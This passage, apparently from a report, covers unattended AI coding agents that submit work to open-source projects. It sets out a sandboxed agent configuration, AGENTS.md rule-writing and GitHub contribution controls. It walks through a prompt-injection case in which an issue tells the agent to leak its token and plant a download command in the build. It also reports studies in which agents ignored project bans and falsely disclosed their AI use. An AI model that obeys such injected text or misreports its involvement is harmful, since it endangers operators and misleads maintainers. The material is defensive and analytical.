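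Readers disputed how careful those reviews were. In the comments on *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks*, one critic cited two merged changes to XML-Parser as examples of what a person approves when reviewing 190 pull requests a week. Rinaldo replied that he remembered both decisions and stood by them, though one had broken other software and needed a quick fix. He doesn't say how long he spent on each review. At ten minutes each, 575 reviews would take 96 hours, or 32 hours a week, which is possible but leaves little time for difficult changes.

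The releases also had problems that review missed. A version of IPC-Run published on 22 March produced 103 failure reports from CPAN's testing network, and a corrected version five days later produced none. One release of YAML-Syck had 52 failures. Two versions later it had none, but a different fault then caused 86. Rinaldo argues that these failures exposed platforms his tests had never covered. That may be true, but users received the faulty versions first. One commenter suggested trial releases to catch such faults earlier, but Rinaldo doubted they would reveal damage to other people's software.

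The arrangement left the reviewing and most of the repair work to Rinaldo, who had chosen to run the agent. He could reject a bad approach without explaining himself to a stranger, and no outside maintainer had to read the agent's work. When he considered offering similar help to LibXML, which someone else maintains, he left the decision to its maintainer. An operator whose agent works in other people's projects can always ask the maintainers first, but can have the agent's changes reviewed before merging only if the maintainers agree to review them.

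### A configuration that keeps the agent at home

Suppose an operator wants an agent that may read any public repository, may write only to the operator's repositories, and must ask before contacting anyone other than the operator, including people who comment in those repositories. The configuration below separates reading from writing, as Agentic Workflows does, but an operator could build it on an ordinary computer.

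| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Agent's container | No saved logins, SSH keys or browser profile; one fine-grained token with no write permissions |
| Network | Only GitHub, the sites that supply packages for tests, and a proxy that holds the model's key |
| Publishing program | Runs outside the container with a second fine-grained token, which can write code and pull requests in three named repositories and expires after 30 days |
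| Permitted requests | Push to a new branch; open a draft pull request |
| Caps | One pull request per run and three per day; a monthly spending limit |
| Text filter | Disables every @mention and every reference to another repository, including those in commit messages |
| Outbox | A folder for all other messages, which the operator reads and posts by hand |
| Instructions | Put proposed messages in the outbox; stop if the publishing program refuses a request |

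The text filter is necessary because an agent can contact strangers without leaving its operator's repository. GitHub notifies a user when someone writes an @ sign followed by their username. If a pull request refers to an issue in another project, GitHub can add an entry to that issue's timeline, where the project's maintainers will find it.

In Agentic Workflows, these settings cover the publishing part for the repository that contains the workflow:

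```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
safe-outputs:
  mentions: false
  allowed-github-references: []
  create-pull-request:
    max: 1
    draft: true
    fallback-as-issue: false
```

The cap here applies to each run, so the operator would also have to schedule no more than three runs a day.

When the agent finds the leap-year bug in a stranger's library, it can read the code and write a fix in its container. If it tries to open a pull request, the publishing program will block it because the library isn't one of the three repositories. Even if the operator had mistakenly used a wildcard, GitHub would currently reject the request, though that may change when GitHub closes the gap in fine-grained tokens. The agent instead puts its fix and a proposed description in the outbox. The operator can then read both, check the library's rules, and either open the pull request personally or drop the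 idea.

**An issue contains hostile instructions.** The instructions are to post the agent's token as a comment and to add a command to the operator's build that downloads an unknown program. If the model obeys, the comment fails because the token is read-only, and anyone who obtained the token could use it only to read public information. But the publishing program would accept the altered build file as a draft pull request in the operator's own repository, and CI might run the command before the operator had looked at it.

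The publishing program should therefore also refuse changes to build and CI files, and CI shouldn't start on the agent's branches until the operator has read the changes. Waiting for that review matters even if the program blocks those files, because an attacker could put the same command in an ordinary test. Pull requests from Agentic Workflows don't start CI by default.

**A stranger asks a question on one of the agent's pull requests.** The pull request is in the operator's repository, so the allowlist permits a reply. The publishing program's token would permit one too, because write access to pull requests on GitHub includes commenting on them. Only the short list of permitted requests prevents the agent from answering, so its draft reply goes to the outbox. The stranger may have to wait several days if the operator is away. An operator who finds that too slow could approve a fixed message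 in advance, saying that a person will reply, and let the program post it.

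## How to state a rule where an agent will read it

Maintainers can't change the settings of a stranger's agent, but they can write rules in the repository for it to read. Such a rule works only if the text reaches the model and the model follows it. Putting the rule in the right file helps it reach the model but does much less to make the model follow it.

### Which files reach the model

Contributors usually start with CONTRIBUTING.md, but the main coding agents, such as Bob, automatically load only files with particular names. An agent can open other files, but it may never do so if it has been told to fix an issue.

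The table follows the documentation for Claude Code from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* and GitHub's *Support for different types of custom instructions*.

| Product | Project files it uses as instructions |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md; by default, AGENTS.md only if there is no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it |
| Codex | AGENTS.md, up to a default total of 32 KiB; other names only if the operator lists them |
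| Copilot cloud agent | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or GEMINI.md, plus Copilot's own instruction files |
| Copilot's command-line version | AGENTS.md, plus Copilot's own instruction files |

None of these products loads CONTRIBUTING.md by default. According to GitHub, AutoGPT's maintainers first improved their contributor guidelines and documentation and wrote a wiki, but agents' pull requests didn't change. They then put instructions in CLAUDE.md, which Copilot and Codex ignored at the time. Finally, they moved the rules to AGENTS.md and pointed the CLAUDE.md files to it. They also added "skills", instruction files with a short description that an agent uses to decide when to load the rest.

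*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on issues from repositories with written rules on AI. When the relevant rule was not in a file that loads automatically, the agents opened the file containing it in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%).

An unattended agent can miss even a file with the right name. Codex reads its instruction files only when it starts, from the project's root down to the folder it is working in. So if it starts in the operator's own folder and later downloads a stranger's repository, it doesn't load that repository's AGENTS.md. Claude Code loads instruction files in subfolders as it opens other files there, but an operator's CLAUDE.md in the parent folder normally stops it from reading the project's AGENTS.md, though it would still load a CLAUDE.md in the project. A home-made bot that sends the issue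 straight to a model may load no instruction files.

A project can reach the most agents by keeping its rules in AGENTS.md and adding a CLAUDE.md with the single line `@AGENTS.md`, which makes Claude Code import the rules.

### What existing rules forbid

Projects differ in how much AI use they forbid, and an agent needs different information to apply each kind of rule.

| What the rule forbids | Example | What the agent has to know |
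|---|---|---|
| Any AI-written or AI-assisted work | The strictest projects tested by Yang and colleagues | Only that it is an AI |
| Work written entirely or mainly by AI | llama.cpp, Processing | How much of the change a person wrote |
| Submission by an autonomous agent | Scientific Python's templates | Whether a person is directing and checking it |
| Undisclosed use of AI | Django | Which tools it and its operator used |

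llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, allows AI only in a supporting role. The copy of its AGENTS.md that Debian distributes with version 8461 permits an agent to explain the code, review a person's work or complete repetitive lines. If a user asks it to fix an issue, the agent must stop and send the user to the contributing guide. If the user insists, it must warn that reviewers are less likely to accept the work. These orders assume that a user is present. An unattended agent has nobody to send to the guide, and the file doesn't tell it what to do in that case.

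The *AGENTS.md* (2025) for Processing, a programming environment popular with artists, has similar rules. It also tells agents to stop if somebody else is assigned to the issue or the maintainers haven't approved it for work. zk0x's bounty hunter would have avoided at least one wasted pull request by following that rule.

A guide from Scientific Python, a community of projects for scientific computing, offers three templates for a file called AI_POLICY.md. The most permissive allows AI-assisted work on the same terms as any other, the middle one requires a maintainer's prior agreement, and the strictest prohibits unsolicited AI-generated pull requests. All three ban autonomous agents. But the table of products above doesn't list AI_POLICY.md, so a project that uses a template should repeat that ban in AGENTS.md.

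Django, a framework for building websites, requires contributors to disclose any AI tools they used and what they used each one for. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) includes this rule among 823 mandatory ones collected from 12 Python projects. Eleven of the 12 projects had rules on AI.

### Apache's order not to publish

Most contribution policies address the person who is supposed to control the agent. The Apache Software Foundation's *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)* addresses the agent instead. It argues that telling the agent not to post its work stops it from posting, whereas telling a person to review the work doesn't. The foundation hasn't yet adopted the draft as guidance.

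Under the draft's model wording, the agent writes to a branch or a drafts folder. It must not post anything, merge anything or push to a release channel. If a task requires sending a message, the agent writes the text and reports that a person must send it. A named person must approve the work, and the agent may not merge it even if it has permission to do so. The wording exempts triage labels and status tags.

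The draft also gives a legal reason. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required publishers to label AI-generated text meant to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed the text and a named person takes editorial responsibility for it. Keeping the agent out of the publishing step helps a project qualify for this exemption, but only if a person actually does the review. The draft therefore advises projects to delete any rule they won't enforce.

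It also leaves legal judgements to people. An agent that writes "no third party material" in a commit message hasn't checked anything, and the note could make a later reader think someone had.

### How often agents comply

Tests of agents don't support Apache's confidence that telling an agent not to post will stop it. Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and with GPT-5.5, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 106 issues from 49 repositories. Each agent had to fix an issue and prepare commits and a pull request description.

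The researchers tested each agent first with the unmodified repository, then with the relevant rule copied word for word into AGENTS.md. When an agent broke a rule in the unmodified repository, they told it which clause it had broken and gave it one chance to correct the submission. The table shows the lowest and highest compliance rates among the four agents.

| What the rule requires | Unmodified repository | Rule copied into AGENTS.md | After one correction |
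|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | Not estimated | 0–33% |

The agents were much better at disclosing AI use or running tests than at withdrawing their work. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks more reliably than the others, but it withdrew none of its 30 contributions when the researchers told it to withdraw its work from projects that ban AI. Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box declaring that no AI was involved.

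Apache's order not to publish is most like a rule that leaves a step to a person. Judging by the paper's run counts, nearly all the rules of this kind were already in files the agents loaded automatically. None of the agents obeyed one without a correction, but each had only nine or ten valid runs, so the true rate could be well above zero.

The test defined refusal strictly. Nothing was published, so preparing a pull request counted as submitting it, although an agent might have expected its user to read the work first. An agent that produced nothing counted as refusing only if it gave the project's policy as its reason. Newer models may behave differently, and agents might be more willing to abandon a task they chose themselves than one a user gave them.

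Dang and colleagues tested more recent but mostly small, cheap models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They gave the agents the address of the contribution rules and told them to look there before starting. The agents tried to fetch the rules in 28.9% of runs and got any of the text in 12.6%. Depending on the harness, they complied with 15% to 21% of the applicable rules on AI. This was the lowest compliance rate for any category of rule.

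When researchers put all of a project's rules in one local file, agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, but compliance with the AI rules rose only to 27–31%. The file's length may have been part of the problem, since some projects had well over 100 rules. Anthropic recommends keeping an instruction file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer ones less consistently.

Rules that call for judgement may do even worse. In *AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md addition to SciPy repository*, a forum discussion about the scientific computing library, one participant tested a draft AGENTS.md that discouraged low-value changes. He asked Claude Code to make the kind of change that SciPy had recently rejected in a pull request. It made the change both with and without the warning. When he asked it directly whether the change suited the project, it called the case borderline and suggested asking first. He expected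 a flat ban on AI-drafted contributions to work better but didn't test one, and the results from Yang and colleagues suggest it might not.

Compliance may be low partly because the agent already has an order from its operator. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) reports that the format's official guidance gives a user's explicit instructions priority over the file. An operator who tells an agent to submit fixes can therefore override a project's ban without having read it.

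AutoGPT had more success with a rule that adds a step. It told agents that it would automatically close any pull request that didn't follow its template. GitHub reports that agents began following the template before AutoGPT had run the software that closes those pull requests. GitHub gives no counts, but its account fits the pattern in the table.

### Asking for disclosure openly

Disclosure rules require an extra step of a kind that agents can often complete. Godot (2026) plans to require contributors to disclose in the pull request any use of AI to write code, and to limit that use to menial tasks such as code completion. Godot already bans autonomous agents from its repository automatically, and the new policy would make this explicit.

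Godot openly states what it wants to know and why, whereas awesome-mcp-servers got agents to reveal themselves by offering to fast-track their pull requests. An open request is fairer to people who use AI within the rules and, unlike a trick, still works once people know its purpose. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, two of the four agents disclosed AI use in over three quarters of runs when AGENTS.md contained an open request.

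However, Godot gives operators of autonomous agents a reason to hide them, since admitting to one leads to a ban. The policy is more likely to bring honest answers from people who use AI for small tasks than to expose unattended agents. It also gives maintainers a clear reason to close a pull request if the contributor hid using AI.

*doc: add AGENTS.md* (2025), a proposal for Bitcoin Core, would require agents to add a line to their commit messages naming the AI tool. This could expose some operators who don't read their agents' work. One participant worried that people would reveal their use of AI by accident. Another replied that anyone who wanted to hide it but didn't read their own commit messages would be at fault. The rule isn't a trick, because it is public. But a careful contributor may also leave the line in, so its presence doesn't prove that the operator failed to read the work.

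### Rewriting a vague rule

Suppose the date library has this sentence in its CONTRIBUTING.md: "Please avoid low-quality AI contributions." An agent that has just fixed the leap-year bug and passed the tests has no reason to think that its work is low-quality. Its operator may never have opened the file. The maintainer could put this at the top of AGENTS.md instead:

```markdown
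## Before you submit anything

Do not open a pull request, issue or comment in this project unless a person has read the finished text or code and then told you to submit it.

This applies to every file, including tests and documentation,
and to issues labelled "good first issue".

If no person has done this, leave your work on a branch in your
operator's fork. End the task by reporting: "Ready for a person
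to review. Not submitted."
```

| Part of the rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | Contributing something of low quality | Submitting without a person's approval |
| Scope | Unclear | Pull requests, issues and comments, for every file |
| What to do instead | Nothing stated | Leave the work on a branch and report it |
| Location | CONTRIBUTING.md | Start of AGENTS.md, with a CLAUDE.md that imports it |

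The new rule avoids the word "autonomous" because an agent may not know whether it counts as autonomous. It can usually tell from its session whether somebody approved the finished work. Approval must come after the work is finished, because otherwise an operator could write "I approve everything" in the standing prompt. The final report lets the agent complete its task without submitting.

The rule should be in visible text, because Claude Code removes HTML comments when it loads CLAUDE.md. It should also come early, since Codex stops adding instruction files once they reach the size limit. A copy in CONTRIBUTING.md would inform human contributors and the few agents that open that file.

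The maintainer should test the rule before relying on it, for example by giving several agents an old issue in a private copy of the project, with and without the rule. Developers proposing AGENTS.md text for Drupal, a system for managing websites, tested it on several models, found that some followed it better than others, and suggested a three-month trial.

Many agents would probably break this rule too, given the results for rules that leave a step to a person. It could still help when an operator is paying attention. A participant in the SciPy discussion says he first learned of AGENTS.md because his agent kept reporting that projects weren't accepting pull requests.

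### Why agents distrust such instructions

Developers teach agents to be suspicious of outside text to guard against prompt injection. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises that untrusted data should never directly control what an agent does. OpenClaw tells its users to treat links, attachments and pasted instructions as hostile by default, and it lists a request to read a file and do exactly what it says as a warning sign. A project makes roughly the same request when it tells agents to read and follow its contributing guide.

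The models' own rules are similar. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each instruction has a level of authority. In the 2025 version, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI comes first, then the developer, then the user, and the model ignores instructions in untrusted data by default. Claude's constitution likewise tells Claude to take instructions only from its principals (the parties it works for), according to *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. A maintainer who has never met the operator is not a principal.

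An opt-out marker, meaning any text by which a project declines agents' contributions, is therefore the kind of text that agents learn not to obey. Instruction files partly avoid this problem because, according to NVIDIA, tools such as Codex trust AGENTS.md by design, which also gives attackers a way in. That trust makes sense when the operator or a colleague wrote the file. When an agent works on strangers' projects, a cautious operator has good reason to stop it from loading their instruction files, but this would also hide any opt-out markers in those files.

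One reply is that agents can safely obey restrictions even if they ignore other outside instructions, because a restriction only reduces what they do. An agent that obeys a forged "do not open pull requests here" misses a chance to contribute, whereas obeying a forged "you may post your token here" could give an attacker the token.

But some restrictions are dangerous even though they reduce what the agent does. "Don't run the security scan" removes a check, and "don't tell your operator about this file" hides an attack. Someone could also forge an opt-out for their own benefit, such as a rival for a $50 bounty who comments on the issue that the project refuses agents.

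An agent should obey a restriction on submitting work if the restriction is in a file on the project's main branch. People without write access can't change that file unless a maintainer merges their change. Obeying the restriction doesn't stop the agent from running checks or reporting to its operator, so a forged one would at worst prevent a contribution.

Real instruction files don't always fit this rule, because they mix restrictions with commands. Processing's file, for example, tells agents to copy a long section of its rules into every instruction file they write for the project. An agent that accepts only restrictions would have to ignore this command but still obey the file's ban on fully AI-generated pull requests.

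Yang and colleagues found that agents mostly ignored bans, even though bans are the safest restrictions to obey. An operator can avoid depending on the model by having ordinary code look for an opt-out before the model starts work. That code then makes the decision, using the project's file only as a source of information. OpenAI similarly recommends extracting only specific fields from outside text, such as a choice from a fixed list. But projects write their rules on agents in free text, so a simple program can easily misread them.

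### No equivalent of robots.txt

Projects seem to have no common machine-readable standard for opting out of agents' pull requests. Kearns notes that AGENTS.md has no required sections or fixed structure, so it has no standard field for opting out. The documentation for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot describes instruction files but no opt-out field. Scientific Python points to a community list of AI policies covering well over 100 projects. People can consult the list, but it isn't a standard that agents follow.

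Websites have used a similar file, robots.txt, since the 1990s. It lists the pages that automatic visitors, such as search engine crawlers, should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, as it is with a rule in AGENTS.md.

robots.txt has a fixed location and simple syntax, so a crawler's developer can write the check once and have ordinary code apply it before each visit. But a rule in AGENTS.md usually reaches the model after the agent has chosen an issue, and the model may put finishing the task ahead of the rule.

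An equivalent for repositories could be one line, such as `unattended-pull-requests: no`, in a file with an agreed name. An agent's search program could read the line before selecting an issue, which would also save the operator the cost of a fix that nobody wants. If the program accepted only "yes" or "no", an attacker couldn't use the line to give the agent other instructions. Operators could still ignore it.

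Such a standard would also need a rule for projects that haven't added the line. A crawler may normally visit a site that has no robots.txt. The same default for pull requests would leave most projects open to agents, since only 7 of 316 repositories in one sample had stated a policy on them.

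## How to limit who may submit work and how much

Agents often ignore written rules, but they can't get past a platform that refuses the submission. GitHub's settings can restrict submissions based on an account's age, its access to the project, and how many pull requests it already has open. They don't check whether a person or a program is using the account, so they can also block human newcomers.

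| Setting | Available since | Who can't submit |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary interaction limit | Before 2026 | New accounts, people new to the project, or everyone without write access |
| Cap on open pull requests | June 2026 | Anyone without write access who has reached the cap |
| Issues from collaborators only | June 2026 | Everyone without triage or write access |
| Pull requests from collaborators only | February 2026 | Everyone without write access |
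| Pull requests turned off | February 2026 | Everyone, including the maintainers |

### Temporary interaction limits

Interaction limits are the mildest setting because they expire. GitHub first offered them for heated discussions, and GitHub's *Introducing temporary interaction limits* describes a version that always ended after 24 hours. Maintainers can now choose a day, three days, a week, a month or six months. During that time, the people affected can't comment, open issues or pull requests, or react with emojis. GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository* lists three levels:

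- **Existing users** blocks accounts less than 24 hours old, except those of collaborators and people who have contributed before.
- **Prior contributors** blocks everyone who has never contributed to the project's default branch and isn't a collaborator.
- **Repository collaborators** blocks everyone without write access.

The first level stops few agents. The agent sami openlife had a two-day-old account when it went looking for bounties, and Kai Gritun's account would have faced the limit only on its first day. The second level stops almost any agent that is new to the project, but an agent can get past it with one merged typo fix. An agent that runs on a timer can also come back when the limit ends.

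An owner can turn on an interaction limit for all of their public repositories at once, as GitHub's *Powerful updates to temporary interaction limits* explains. This would help against an agent that works through one person's projects one after another.

### A cap on each person's open pull requests

Since 17 June 2026, maintainers of public GitHub repositories have been able to cap how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once. Someone who reaches the cap can't open another until an earlier one is closed or merged. Maintainers can exempt up to 100 trusted people without giving them write access. Pull requests opened by Copilot or another agent count towards the cap of the person using it, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*.

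Since August, GitHub has let organisations set the cap for all their repositories at once (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Chiang (2026) reports in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that on 28 October GitHub also began letting maintainers automatically exempt accounts that have reached a chosen age or have had a chosen number of pull requests merged in the repository.

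The cap works best when a few accounts send many pull requests. Some contributors to OpenClaw used automated systems to search the project for issues and had several hundred pull requests open at once, which a cap of five would have prevented. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a program for installing software, says enthusiastic users used to send many pull requests that each needed nearly the same review. Tindle says the cap has made AutoGPT's maintainers want to review pull requests again. GitHub chose these comments for its own announcement and gives no counts from before and after the cap.

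The cap stops far fewer pull requests when many accounts send one each. Raskin and colleagues found that the median author of a pull request marked as slop had sent only one. In click, a Python library for building command-line programs, 256 accounts sent the 291 marked pull requests. Counting only marked pull requests, a cap of one could have stopped at most 35 of them (12%). Across all 76 affected repositories, the averages in the paper imply about 1,207 author-repository pairs. A cap of one could therefore have stopped at most 579 of the 1,786 marked pull requests (32%), and only if each author's pull requests to a project were open at the same time.

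Under a cap on open pull requests, an agent can submit another each time one closes. Half of the marked pull requests that maintainers didn't merge closed within about six and a half hours. If a maintainer always took that long and an agent replaced each closed pull request at once, it could submit about 26 a week under a cap of one. It could submit even more by closing its own pull requests. A maintainer may therefore receive fewer pull requests by leaving a bad one open than by closing it promptly.

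Draft pull requests don't count towards the cap, so an agent could open 50 drafts and stay within a cap of one. Developers pointed out this loophole, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only*. GitHub's Camilla Moraes replied that maintainers can filter drafts out of their review list, and that most complaints had concerned pull requests marked as ready for review. She said GitHub might reconsider.

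### Collaborators only, or no pull requests at all

A project can also accept pull requests only from collaborators, who in an organisation's repository are people with at least write access, according to GitHub's *Disabling pull requests*. Everyone else can still read and comment on existing pull requests. The restriction stops strangers' agents from submitting any, but to let a reliable outsider keep proposing changes, the maintainers would have to let her change the project directly.

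The equivalent setting for issues can stop a flood of automated bug reports, but it leaves pull requests open. It also prevents users who can't program from reporting faults in the ordinary way. GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) introduced the setting on 29 June for people with write access, and GitHub extended it to people with triage access in August.

The strictest setting turns pull requests off. The tab disappears, and nobody can open new pull requests or see old ones until the project turns the feature back on. GitHub recommends this mainly for copies of projects developed elsewhere and for code that its owners want to publish without managing contributions. An active project would lose access to its record of reviews while pull requests were off.

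Some projects that refuse outside pull requests still use agents. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, names Flue and tldraw as two that refuse them partly because AI usually writes them, and whose maintainers have their own agents make the changes instead. These agents take instructions from people who know the project and can stop the agents.

### One account in 95 repositories

Each setting described so far applies to a single repository, owner or organisation. The agent Kai Gritun submitted 103 pull requests to 95 repositories, so only 8 were repeat submissions to the same repository. If all 95 had limited the agent to one open pull request at a time, they would have blocked at most those 8 (7.8%), and fewer if any of its earlier pull requests had closed before it submitted the next one.

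When GitHub promoted the cap in June, it acknowledged that a per-repository cap "does nothing" when someone opens pull requests across hundreds of repositories at once. It was exploring controls that would work across repositories, including rate limits and signs of trustworthiness. The additions since then don't solve this problem, because an organisation-wide cap doesn't affect what an account does in other organisations' projects, and the October change only adds exemptions.

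GitHub's rate limits apply to an account across the site, but they are far too high to help a project limit submissions. According to GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, an account may generally make no more than 80 content-creating requests a minute and 500 an hour, including actions on the website.

| | Pace |
|---|---|
| Kai Gritun | About 7 pull requests a day |
| dogood on its busiest reported day | 127 pull requests |
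| GitHub's general limit | 500 content-creating requests an hour |

At 80 requests a minute, Kai Gritun could have opened all 103 pull requests in under two minutes. Each pull request involves other requests, such as comments, but even at ten requests per pull request, the agent would have averaged only about 74 requests a day. GitHub says it sets lower limits for some kinds of content and may apply other limits without disclosing why. If any of these limits covers pull requests, it didn't stop dogood from opening 127 in a day.

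GitHub sets these limits to prevent abuse and keep its service available, and a few hundred pull requests do not strain its servers. GitLab also limits requests rather than submissions. GitLab (2026) announced lower limits for free accounts from 19 October 2026 and expected almost no users to notice.

To protect maintainers, a limit would have to count the pull requests an account opens in projects where it has no write access. A limit of ten a week would have allowed Kai Gritun 20 pull requests in its two weeks and blocked the other 83. Few volunteers contribute to more than ten unfamiliar projects in a week, but someone fixing the same broken link in many projects would need an exemption. An operator could still avoid the limit by using several accounts.

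### Automated accounts and suspension

GitHub's terms of service have long allowed automated accounts, as long as a person registers each one and is responsible for what it does. A maintainer who wants GitHub to suspend an account therefore has to show that the account is doing harm, not just that it is automated. GitHub says it does not tolerate abuse and asks maintainers to contact its support team if they are thinking of turning off pull requests because of abusive strangers.

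One can easily argue that sending the same broken tests to 160 projects is abuse, but the case is harder to make against an agent that sends each project a single pull request and whose pull requests mostly work. Each maintainer sees only one submission, which may be reasonable.

Ignoring a rate limit can also lead to a ban. When a program exceeds the limit, GitHub rejects the request and tells the program to wait, usually for at least a minute. GitHub warns that it may ban a program that keeps sending requests during that time.

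Projects can act sooner, but an account banned from one project can still submit work to others. Raskin and colleagues cite vLLM, a program for running language models, as a project that may ban a new account for opening many pull requests.

### Lists of trusted people

Maintainers could use Vouch to share what they know about an agent that moves between projects. Mitchell Hashimoto designed the system and uses it for his terminal program, Ghostty. Each project that uses Vouch keeps a list of people who may contribute ("vouched") and people who may not ("denounced"). Hashimoto, writing as mitchellh in *Vouch*, calls the system experimental.

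Suppose the date library adopts it. A newcomer opens an issue about leap years and says she would like to fix it. A maintainer replies with the single word "vouch", and the software adds her name to a text file in the repository. When she opens a pull request, an automatic job finds her on the list and leaves it open. If she weren't listed, the job could close it. The file might look like this:

```text
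# People who may open pull requests, and one who may not
leap-day-fixer
-pull-request-machine Submitted unreviewed tests
```

Unlike GitHub's own settings, the job runs only after somebody opens a pull request, so it doesn't prevent the submission, but it saves the maintainer from having to read or close it. Registered bots and people with write access pass without being on the list, but an agent on an ordinary account, such as Kai Gritun's, has to be on it.

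A project can also let everyone contribute except the people it has denounced. This is easier on newcomers, but an operator can get around a denouncement by opening a new account. A new account doesn't help if the project requires vouching, because nobody has vouched for it.

Vouch can also read other projects' lists. If the first maintainer to notice Kai Gritun had denounced it, every project that read that maintainer's list could have closed the agent's pull requests automatically. No GitHub setting described above can do this. But it would work only among projects that use Vouch and trust each other's lists, and it would also spread mistakes. A newcomer denounced by one irritable maintainer could be shut out of other projects, and a careless vouch could admit an agent to all of them. According to *Vouch* (Willison, 2026), Hashimoto lets each project decide whom to vouch for and whom to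 denounce.

The list also does not show how someone made a particular change. A trusted contributor can give an agent her token and leave it to run unattended, and Vouch will accept whatever the agent submits under her name.

### Discussion or assignment before code

Some projects ask contributors to discuss a change, or to have the issue assigned to them, before writing code. If people follow this rule, a maintainer can turn down an unwanted idea in a sentence instead of reviewing a finished patch. Assigning issues also helps prevent duplicate patches.

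Requiring a pull request to link to an issue is much weaker than requiring the contributor to be assigned to that issue, because somebody at the project has to agree to an assignment. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, 66.6% of the pull requests marked as slop already linked to an issue, so a link requirement would have excluded at most about a third of them. Agents that start from an issue already have its number. The project behind OWASP Nettacker, a security tool, enforces assignment by automatically closing a pull request if the issue is assigned to another contributor.

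GitHub has no setting that accepts pull requests only from people assigned to an issue. Two developers asked for a similar setting in June, and Moraes said that GitHub could explore assignment as a sign of trust. For now, a project that wants this rule has to write its own automated check or have a maintainer check assignments by hand.

Requiring contributors to talk first won't expose every agent, since some of the agents that visited awesome-mcp-servers replied to comments. Mentors in Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with open-source projects, have tried stronger tests. Google's *How to avoid, identify, and quickly sort through AI generated contributor proposals* includes their advice to reject applicants who haven't joined the project's chat, and to ask for a one-minute video that shows the applicant's face. A video may be a reasonable request for someone who will work with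 a mentor for months, but few people would record one to submit a small fix, such as correcting a leap-year rule.

The same guide suggests asking each applicant for two or three pull requests before the proposal. These show whether applicants can work with the project, but the requirement gives them a reason to send small changes that the project may not need.

### Merged changes as false credentials

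Maintainers often trust people whose work they have merged before, so even a trivial merged change can help a contributor gain trust. OpenClaw gave contributors badges based on how many of their pull requests had been merged, and its maintainers treated the badges as a sign of trust. People then began copying other contributors' pull requests to collect merges. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, Vincent Koc, one of the maintainers, describes this as an attempt to build credibility. The maintainers had to work out which pull request in each set of duplicates was the original.

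GitHub's October exemptions could create the same incentive. Suppose the date library has a cap of one pull request and exempts anyone with three merged pull requests. An agent could correct three spelling mistakes, one after another, and then open as many pull requests as it liked. Each correction might deserve to be merged, but the three together wouldn't show that the agent can do anything more than correct spelling. An exemption based on account age is even easier to get, because the operator only has to wait.

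A maintainer could make this harder by exempting people by name and leaving the automatic rules off. The exemption list holds 100 people, which is enough for most projects. Choosing people by name also lets the maintainer consider what they contributed and how they responded to questions, which a count of merges doesn't measure.

OpenClaw's maintainers now look for evidence about the change itself. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, values screenshots and transcripts of the contributor's conversation with the agent, because they show how the change was made and whether anyone tested it. A transcript from an unattended agent might show that no person took part after the first instruction. But an agent can also supply screenshots, and an operator could edit or invent a transcript.

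None of these limits protects a project from someone who patiently earns trust in order to misuse it. Chiang points out that the attackers behind the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm published malicious code from developer accounts that others already trusted. Caps and trust lists can reduce the number of pull requests a maintainer has to read, but the maintainer still needs to read those from trusted people.

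### Removing the reward

A project can also discourage submissions by no longer paying for them. In April 2019, curl began paying for reports of security vulnerabilities. It confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid researchers more than $100,000 in total. The payments ended on 31 January 2026 because curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wanted to remove people's reason for inventing reports.

In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports sent to curl described a real vulnerability, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did. The average number of reports curl's volunteers had to read to find one real vulnerability therefore rose from fewer than seven to more than 20.

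By April 2026 Stenberg said that curl no longer received AI slop as security reports. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) adds that he was getting a growing number of very good reports, nearly all of them made with AI's help. Ending the payments probably discouraged people who were only after money, but it can't by itself explain why the remaining reports increased in both number and quality. Improved models are a likely reason for that. Because the payments ended and the models improved within a few months of each other, curl's experience doesn't show how much of the improvement in reports came from ending the payments.

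This evidence also concerns security reports, many of which people sent by hand, rather than pull requests from unattended agents. For such pull requests, the case for removing rewards depends more on how the agents search for tasks. Ending a bounty can hide an issue from agents that search for bounties, like zk0x's, but not from agents that look for beginner tasks or famous projects.

The honest researchers who found those 87 faults lose their payment too. Some will report faults anyway, but others may work on projects that still pay. A project that wants to keep paying could reward contributors it already knows, although this again favours them over newcomers.

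### What each control costs a newcomer

Consider a person who has never contributed to the date library and has one good fix for the leap-year bug.

| Control | What happens to the newcomer |
|---|---|
| Temporary limit, existing users | Nothing, unless her account is less than a day old |
| Temporary limit, prior contributors | She waits up to six months |
| Cap of one | She can submit the fix, but a second one may have to wait |
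| Issues from collaborators only | She can submit the fix but can't report a bug she is unable to fix |
| Pull requests from collaborators only | She can report the bug but can't submit the fix |
| Pull requests turned off | She can report the bug and link to her own copy of the code |
| Vouching or assignment first | She has to ask and wait for an answer |
| No reward | She can submit the fix but won't be paid |

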